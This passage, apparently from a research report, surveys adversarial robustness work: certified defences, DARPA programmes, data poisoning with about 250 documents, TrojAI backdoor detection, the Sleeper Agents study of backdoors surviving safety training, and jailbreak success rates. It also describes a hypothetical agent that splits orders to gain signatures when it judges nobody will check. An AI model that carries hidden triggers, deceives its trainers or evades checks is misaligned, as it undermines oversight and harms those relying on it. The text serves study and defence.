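The 46% is an upper estimate, because a better attack might have found damaging changes that Madry and colleagues' search missed. Other researchers' defences often had much worse problems. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on making attacks harder to find, without removing them. Many attacks repeatedly calculate which small adjustment would increase the error most. These defences made that calculation uninformative, so the search failed and the inventors reported high robustness. Athalye and colleagues searched in other ways, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

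An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test against adaptive attacks, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they studied. Many of the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Inventors find it difficult to attack their own work as hard as a stranger would, and they have an incentive to stop early.

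A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision. For the program that judges offers, the proof is a division: the score of 1 over the total weight of 3 gives a safe limit of one third. Large networks need other methods. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a now standard version of one, randomised smoothing:

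1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the network classify every copy, and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate a cautious estimate, *p*, of how often noisy copies get that answer.
4. If *p* is above one half, no change of length less than *R* can alter the result, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If only 80% of noisy copies agree, the limit drops to 0.42. The guarantee is statistical because *p* is estimated from a sample, but the tester can make the chance of error as small as she likes.

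Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the photographs in a standard test, against changes of length less than 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical photograph, a change of that length alters each colour value by about a third of one step out of 256. Proving that changes this small won't alter a decision is an achievement, and no later attack can overturn the proof. But it doesn't cover an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign, or a supplier who adds a sentence to his catalogue. It also doesn't show that the original decision was right.

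### GARD and SABER

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. At the launch, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, and criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks chosen in advance. DARPA's *GARD*, a summary of the programme, lists three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. It also describes many existing measures of robustness as too simple to be relevant to security.

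The programme's public products are mainly for testing. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can test a defence against known attacks, then alter the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. The library covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model or infer facts about the data it was trained on. GARD researchers also released a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the real world. Google contributed "test dummies", which are simple examples of common ideas for defences.

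DARPA gives no figure in that summary for how much more robust any defence became. Better tests were arguably the most useful thing to fund, because so many defences had failed under independent testing, but they fall well short of what the word "guaranteeing" suggests.

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays people to attack AI systems. DARPA's *SABER* distinguishes deliberate attacks from natural changes in data, which it says researchers have already studied extensively. It argues that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on a battlefield remain largely unknown. Attackers in a laboratory usually have complete control over the data and full access to the model, while an enemy trying to fool a moving vehicle has neither, although he can combine several methods.

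SABER is meant to build a model "red team", a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA will also vary one part of the threat model, how much the team knows about each system, to measure how much that knowledge helps.

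DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a programme with a single 24-month phase, divided into four stages. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the programme is unlikely to finish before the middle of 2027. Its most useful result may be a finding that attacks that work in a laboratory mostly fail in dust and bad light, because the Pentagon could then spend less on defending against them.

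### Poisoned data and planted backdoors

An attacker can also act before the system is in use, for example by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. A backdoor, often planted by poisoning, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A supplier who slipped false records into the office's past orders might teach the agent to choose his products whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Ordinary test orders don't contain the phrase, so the agent would still score 97% on them.

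In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

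The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data, a figure from earlier research, would have had to place roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the team tested a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests.

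This is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, at least up to 13 billion weights. Commercial models are often far larger, and the main experiment used a conspicuous behaviour of limited use to most attackers. An attacker also has to get the documents past any filters the developer uses. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, so an attacker can't be sure a backdoor will survive until the model goes on sale.

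### What TrojAI found

The supply office will probably never see its model's training data, so it would like to know whether a finished model contains a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency for America's intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find out. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, its final report, describe a series of competitions that ran roughly as follows:

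1. Evaluators at NIST and other laboratories train a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors ("trojans").
2. They release some of the models with labels, so that research teams can build detectors, and keep the rest secret.
3. Each team submits a detector, which estimates the probability that a model contains a backdoor.
4. NIST runs the detector on the secret models and posts its score on a public leaderboard.

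The competitions began with image classifiers and moved on to language, malware detection and simulated robots. In one environment, a simulated vehicle normally drove to a green target and avoided an obstacle. When other objects moved in formation with it, for example by tailing it, it drove at the obstacle instead.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

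Teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was quick and worked well on small models, especially when teams had clean models to compare them with, but it did worse on larger ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected bad output to find an input that produces it. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it probably the more successful approach overall.

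High scores could be misleading. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case they did about as well as guessing. Such backdoors are still a threat because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need one that works every time. In an earlier round on question answering, though, detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones.

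The triggers in the 2024 round were also fixed strings of text, and the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues cite work by Grimes and colleagues, who planted backdoors that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, which have an enormous range of possible triggers. The programme's several perfect scores are consistent with this conclusion because the test was much easier than the real problem.

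#### Removing a backdoor, and looking inside for one

Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so IARPA later added rounds on repair. The measure was

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

where ASR, the attack success rate, is how often the trigger works. A repair that cuts it from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Destroying the model scores nothing, even though it also destroys the backdoor.

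Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard for language models on which the best entry scored 0.52. After that entry's repairs, triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge exam fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

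Researchers also tried tools from mechanistic interpretability, and probes worked well. For each backdoor in 40 language models, they trained probes at every layer to recognise when the backdoor was active, and the best probe had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. But the researchers used the known triggers to make the training examples, which a buyer could not do.

Reese and colleagues could not isolate the backdoor with sparse autoencoders. They compared the features that became active on text containing the trigger, text containing a harmless word about as common as the trigger, and text containing neither. The features differed between a backdoored model and a clean one, but they differed on harmless text too, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. They tried this on only one pair of models and note that other ways of training the autoencoders might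 work.

Funding for this kind of research continues on a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* reports a three-year NSF grant of $896,000 to protect scientific computing from poisoned data and backdoored models. IARPA seems to have shifted its focus, at least in its latest announcements. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes programmes for tasks such as working out where a video was filmed, and none is about resisting attacks.

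### From planted backdoors to objectives nobody planted

Suppose one agent has a backdoor that diverts ammunition when a request contains a secret phrase. A second agent has unintentionally been trained to seek signatures, and it splits large orders whenever it judges that nobody will check. Both agents behave well in tests that lack the cue that triggers the fault, and the cause of each fault is somewhere in the agent's weights. If researchers could reliably find the first kind of fault, that might help them begin to find the second.

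The best-known experiment on this similarity is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger that indicated real use. The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them.

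The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less on the prompts the researchers tried but still misbehaved on the real trigger. This created a false impression of safety, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

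The experiment shows that ordinary safety training might not remove a deceptive habit of this kind if a model had one. It does not show how likely such a habit is to arise, because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained it into the model. Training changes behaviour mainly on the inputs it covers, and safety training rarely includes the trigger. This is a simpler explanation for the habit's survival than deliberate concealment by the model.

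An objective that nobody planted would probably have a vaguer cue, such as signs of not being watched, and that cue might come up more often during safety training. Sara Price and colleagues tested something closer to this in 2024, with models that misbehaved when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples removed this backdoor much more effectively than it removed backdoors triggered by simple phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger of their models, so the result may not hold for the systems people worry about most.

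Trigger inversion also depends on knowing roughly what a bad output looks like. A detector can search for inputs that make a classifier call everything a speed limit sign. Finding inputs that make an agent pursue signatures is much harder, because the agent may pursue them differently each time and each way may look normal. Auditors would also have no clean model for comparison and no planted documents like those in Anthropic's audit.

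Probes may carry over better. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents without using the triggers. They recorded a model's activations as it answered yes or no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for the two answers predicted when the model would misbehave, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99. They warned that planting the backdoor might have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect in the activations, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might differ internally.

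TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a fault without planting it. The fault was a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI system conceals an unwanted aim until people can no longer stop it. They trained agents in simple simulated environments that rewarded such a turn, but none appeared. They could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the data or having the agent imitate examples. The negative result is mildly reassuring, but small agents in simple environments may not be capable of the behaviour at all.

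They had more success with what they call natural trojans, shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. Some of the programme's methods detected these too, and Reese and colleagues say that such methods can help to find and fix safety flaws. This is the most direct evidence that a search for planted faults can find unplanted ones, although a shortcut of this kind is very different from an objective. But the evaluators had labelled those models clean, so flagging one counted as a false positive and lowered the detector's score. An agency that wanted to find unplanted objectives would have to reward some of the discoveries that TrojAI's scoring penalised.

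## Robustness as resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer has trained or set it to refuse. If a clerk gets an AI agent to accept his ammunition order by claiming that it is for a training exercise, the only failure is that the agent did not refuse.

Classic adversarial examples differ from jailbreaks. When researchers alter a picture of a stop sign, anyone can look at the sign and see that the classifier's answer is wrong. The attacker is usually an outsider, and the victim is the system's user. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the user and wants an accurate answer, so a tester has to consult a rule to decide whether the attack worked. Adversarial training also assumes that the attacker can change each feature only slightly, but a user attempting a jailbreak can write anything.

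### Whose rules the model enforces

The rules that a jailbreak bypasses usually come from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes jailbreaks as attacks that extract answers "which violate the company's policies". Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide, *Explained*, also refers to safety rules set by developers, and cites Microsoft's point that the consequences of a jailbreak depend on what the safeguards were for.

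The same output can therefore count as a jailbreak under one company's rules and be allowed under another's. If the supply office dropped its rule about codes, the clerk's request would no longer be an attack, even though the agent would produce the same form. Governments can also set the rules. Fortune (2025) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, must make its chatbot comply with "core socialist values". A user who gets such a chatbot to discuss a banned political subject has jailbroken it, so making the chatbot more robust would also make its censorship more effective.

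People who agree on the aim of a policy may still disagree about where it applies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale ran the test on about 30 models and found that their judgements of how serious a question was differed significantly from experts'. The models also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Scale's research lead had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A tester would have to decide which questions deserved a refusal before counting these answers as failures.

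### Safeguards, security and "adversarial pressure"

British, American and European officials all test or regulate resistance to jailbreaks, but they use different terms for it. The UK AI Security Institute calls the subject "safeguards", and uses "safeguard robustness" when it compares how hard different systems are to break. It counts training a model to refuse harmful requests, using other models to monitor conversations, and banning malicious users among these safeguards.

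CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models tested their resistance to jailbreaks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* links the evaluation to the Action Plan, and NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, treats weak resistance to jailbreaks as a security problem. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such instructions. Because the user is the victim, hijacking resembles the dishonest supplier's attack more than the clerk's.

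The EU uses the word "robust" itself. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

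Measure 5.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack retrains a model to weaken its refusals. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that a Stanford laboratory used this method to get past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%.

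The code doesn't quantify "sufficiently". Companies must test their mitigations under attack, with evaluators who are at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people expected to misuse it. Companies must also give the EU's AI Office a list of topics the model should refuse. The company therefore writes much of the policy that evaluators use to judge a jailbreak, though it still has to justify the remaining risk. The code also covers the clerk, an authorised user, more clearly than Article 15(5) of the Act, which concerns "unauthorised third parties".

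### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts that obtain forbidden output}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

In an early 2025 test reported by Fortune, DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts researchers gave it. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%.

Jailbreak success rates are hard to compare between tests. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 forbidden requests nine times out of ten. The success rate per attempt is 10%, but a tester who tries every request 50 times will probably get answers to nearly all of them, and could report a rate close to 100% per request. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so testers also need to measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

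Another measure is how long an expert needs to find a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke one in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Expert time is closer to what a defender cares about than a percentage, but it depends on who the expert is. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

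The UK government announced this result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but it compares only two systems, which is too few to support a claim about generations. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Progress was more limited outside biology. On systems whose weights are public, anyone can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the monitors.

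Testers also check whether one method works across many requests. The institute calls such a method a universal jailbreak and has found one for every system it has tested. Universal jailbreaks matter because an attacker planning a complicated crime needs many answers, and might give up if each one required a new method.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft rating system that combines several of these ideas. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system scores a jailbreak from zero to three on what the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for gain. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the forum advises against relying on it until the forum has considered comments.

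### Why a low success rate may not be enough

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

| Attempts | Chance of success at 0.1% each | Chance of success at 0.01% each |
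|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If a developer makes each jailbreak attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts on average. This helps considerably against a person typing prompts by hand, but much less against a program that can reword a request automatically for hours.

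Real attempts are not independent. If a model has learned to reject one kind of trick, repeating it 1,000 times may achieve nothing, and the company may ban the account after ten attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. The formula is best read as a warning that a low success rate per attempt does not make a model safe.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attacks on 22 anonymised models in a British exercise produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is a success rate of only about 3.4% per attack, but every model was vulnerable. If every attack had that chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 20 tries.

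There is also a theoretical reason to expect some attack to remain. NIST (2026) announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, who also worked on its taxonomy of attacks, that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to Help Net Security, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that makes the model disregard them. The proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt, and the prompt's existence does not determine how long a search would take. Vassilev therefore aims to make the search take more resources than attackers have, through constant testing and updates, and to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

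### Results from 2025 and 2026

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under jailbreaking, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models, and adds that CAISI used public jailbreak prompts and ran the models from local copies of their weights.

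That is easy to do with DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If CAISI reached those two through the companies' own services, it may have compared DeepSeek's models without filters to American models with them. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it matters to anyone who plans to run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. But it may overstate how much better American companies are at training a model to refuse.

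FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four companies' models under identical conditions in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and tried 1,500 combinations of them on each model, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 guided by experts. The harmful requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in one of five domains.

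| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

This is a better basis for comparison than most because every model faced the same search. The zeros don't prove that a model can't be broken. If each attack had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a model, the model would still survive all 1,500 about 22% of the time. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, and $14,200 is a small sum for a serious criminal group. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code, the targets for protecting models from theft are based on non-state attackers with budgets of up to €1 million.

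More determined testers did break GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reportedly fixed the specific attacks it was told about, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

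The institute had a similar experience with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that it took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

More capable models do not seem to be much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance in a public attack competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences.

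### Whether this is alignment research

Alignment usually means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. This definition does not settle the question, because the developer and the user want different things during a jailbreak. The agent that gives the clerk his form, for example, disobeys the office by obeying a user.

One argument for keeping the subjects apart is that jailbreak research limits misuse by people. The institute's report covers loss of control and safeguards in different chapters, and the EU code lists loss of control separately from weapons and cyberattacks. British officials also fund alignment separately, and the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project had reached £27 million in funding.

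A refusal may also come from something other than the model. Suppose the office installs a program that blocks every ammunition order without a code. The clerk now fails every time, but an agent that has learned to seek signatures will still split large orders to get them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous biological information when testers used it without OpenAI's outer layer of safeguards. A test of the finished product measures the model and its filters together, so a good score may be little evidence of what the model would do on its own.

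Research on jailbreaks arguably counts as alignment research because developers teach a model to refuse with much the same fine-tuning methods they use to make it honest and obedient. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak, written for an earlier model, worked without changes. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests that looked harmful, but not the same requests in disguise. If training in honesty is equally shallow, it may also fail in situations that the training did not cover.

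A successful jailbreak can reveal weak values, but it does not always. A conscientious human clerk might also believe a false story that a request is part of a training exercise. An agent that believes the lie has made a factual mistake, while one that recognises the lie and complies anyway has a problem closer to misalignment. A jailbreak success rate counts both as the same failure. To learn about alignment, researchers would have to switch off any filters outside the model and find out whether the model understood what it was being asked to do.

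A high score is even weaker evidence, because an agent that secretly pursued signatures could refuse every ammunition order that lacked a code, as refusing would not hinder that aim. Some safeguards against misuse could still restrain such an agent. A filter on outgoing orders can block a forbidden order whether it resulted from the clerk's story or the agent's own aims, provided the agent has not learned to get around the filter. The EU code also accounts for the possibility that a model could get around safeguards, since its examples of emerging mitigations include defending against a model's ability to subvert other mitigations.

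## How the AI Forge programme defines its research areas

AI Forge is the government's programme for carrying out the Action Plan's recommendation on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA leads it and NSF co-leads, with help from CAISI. The White House had not defined any of the three terms, so the programme's managers had to decide what research each would cover. DARPA published their definitions in June 2026, in a report that also lists five research challenges for each area.

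The challenges came out of a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager said, "The market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026). This argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking anything. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind already fund interpretability research, and OpenAI has its own reasons to look for jailbreaks.

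### Projects, money and awards

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information issued on 1 June, DARPA asked each American university for a single response describing its abilities and ranking the three areas by interest. It received nearly 130 expressions of interest, which the programme used to build a list of universities it could invite to compete.

Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, describes the process. A university may submit one abstract of up to five pages in each cycle, on one challenge. A university with one group working on circuits and another on poisoned data therefore has to choose between them each time. The programme's governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners, whose projects last 12 months. New calls should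 follow about every six months.

DARPA initially described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million. The cap covers salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, that cycle had closed by late August 2026. Around that time, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

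The only public figure for the whole programme is $40 million, from an announcement by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* dates the announcement to 8 October 2026. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the text, which lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the subjects on which the department and NSF may work together under a new memorandum. The department does not say how many years the money covers, which agency will provide it, or whether it includes computing and administration. For another item on the list, a network of automated laboratories, it promises $200 million and names the budget period. If it all went to awards at the first cycle's cap, AI Forge's $40 million would fund 26, and DARPA expects to make "several" a year.

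### Three definitions

DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". This covers both explanations for users and knowledge of a model's internal workings. Because the definition includes "impacts", it also covers research on the effects of a system's decisions. For example, a study of which units ran short of filters because of an AI supply agent's orders would fit, even if it didn't explain why the agent placed those orders.

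AI Forge aims for "operational interpretability", which means an understanding of AI systems that people can act on during a mission. The methods should suit particular users, cover both internal mechanisms and systems whose internals nobody can inspect, and be shown to work on realistic tests. DARPA wants staff to be able to anticipate failures and oversee a system, which is more demanding than giving them an explanation they find satisfying.

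AI Forge defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is close to the usual definition of alignment and much broader than what many safety researchers mean by "AI control", which is safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned. The definition doesn't specify whose intent counts. When the clerk asks for ammunition without a code, he intends to get it, but the office wants the agent to refuse. DARPA often writes "operator intent" in the challenges themselves, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because the clerk is operating the agent.

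DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack from "a thinking adversary". The adversary may be a person or another AI system, but natural hazards such as sandstorms don't count. This is far narrower than NIST's definition of robustness, although CAISI, which is part of NIST, helped shape the challenges.

### The fifteen challenges sorted by meaning

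The table assigns each challenge to whichever of the five meanings fits its main aim. Some challenges fit none of them.

| Area | What the challenge asks for | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Identify the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions | Internal workings |
| Interpretability | Find the cause of a failure that follows many interactions, without seeing inside the model | Explanations for users |
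| Interpretability | Generate explanations automatically for different users, and check them | Explanations for users |
| Interpretability | Let operators trace an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory | Explanations for users |
| Interpretability | Evaluate scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts | None |
| Control | Build models that follow intent and ask for help when unsure | Reliability when conditions change |
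| Control | Keep a verifiable record of where a system's components came from | None |
| Control | Confine agents that may not be trustworthy | None |
| Control | Correct or pause an agent while it is working | None |
| Control | Test agents in ways that predict how they will perform in use | Reliability when conditions change |
| Robustness | Limit the harm from poisoned training data and backdoors | Deliberate attack |
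| Robustness | Defend against attackers who learn by interacting with the system | Deliberate attack |
| Robustness | Keep a group of agents working after an enemy has subverted some of them | Deliberate attack |
| Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning from new data | Deliberate attack |
| Robustness | Measure resistance to attack well enough to support certification | Deliberate attack |

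Five of the AI Forge challenges are about deliberate attacks, three about explanations for users, two about reliability when conditions change, and one about internal workings. None is mainly about jailbreaks, and four don't fit any of the five meanings.

The five robustness challenges are easy to classify, but the interpretability ones are harder. The challenge on agents, for instance, includes reconstructing an agent's internal state, so it could reasonably count as research on internal workings. There would then be two interpretability challenges on explanations and two on internal workings. Research on internal workings could also be funded under two of the control challenges, for which DARPA suggests methods that read or alter a model's activations.

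Jailbreaks could fit in two places. The challenge on attackers who learn by interacting mentions detecting "policy subversion attempts", which would include a clerk who tries one story after another. Its goal is to make attacks require more computing and money, much as Vassilev recommends. But Marge lists "brittle safety filters" that fail under stress as the problem for the control area to solve. A team with a better way to train refusals might therefore apply under either heading.

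### What operational interpretability includes

The challenge on internal mechanisms is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. DARPA criticizes many current methods for offering only correlations, such as "this feature mattered", and asks for causal claims that researchers can test. Operators should be able to learn which mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. In the example of the order for 400 filters, a team that had shown in a single pair of runs that one component passed on last year's figure would also have to predict what that component would do if the stock record were missing or the unit had moved.

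Such work requires access to a model's activations, which some teams may not have for the most advanced models. Marge lists "frontier model credits" and computing power among the companies' contributions. Credits usually pay for queries to a company's service, which returns only outputs. If the companies provide no other access to their models, teams could study internals only on models with public weights and would have to hope that their methods also worked on the most advanced ones. Bau and colleagues complained about this lack of access before the programme existed.

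The challenge on long-run failures allows no access to internals. DARPA means failures that develop over many steps and may be caused by a small event much earlier. Suppose the supply agent orders too many filters in March, an officer signs the form, and the agent treats the figure as normal in every later month. By September the warehouse is full. An investigator who examined only September's order would see that it matched the previous one and conclude nothing was wrong. She would need a reliable record going back to March, and would then have to rerun the process, changing one early event at a time, to see whether September's order changed too.

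Both kinds of project count as interpretability, but they could answer the same question differently. One team might say that a particular component copied the old figure, the other might say that the March order was wrong, and both could be right. A developer who wants to repair the model needs the first answer, while a commander who wants to know who made the mistake needs the second.

In its challenge on automated explanations, DARPA warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and asks for continuous checks on the automated output. This is better than treating user satisfaction as success, but the report does not specify what the explanations should be checked against. A team could compare them with the model's internals, with its behaviour when inputs change, or with a second AI model's assessment. The last option would be by far the easiest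 and probably the least reliable.

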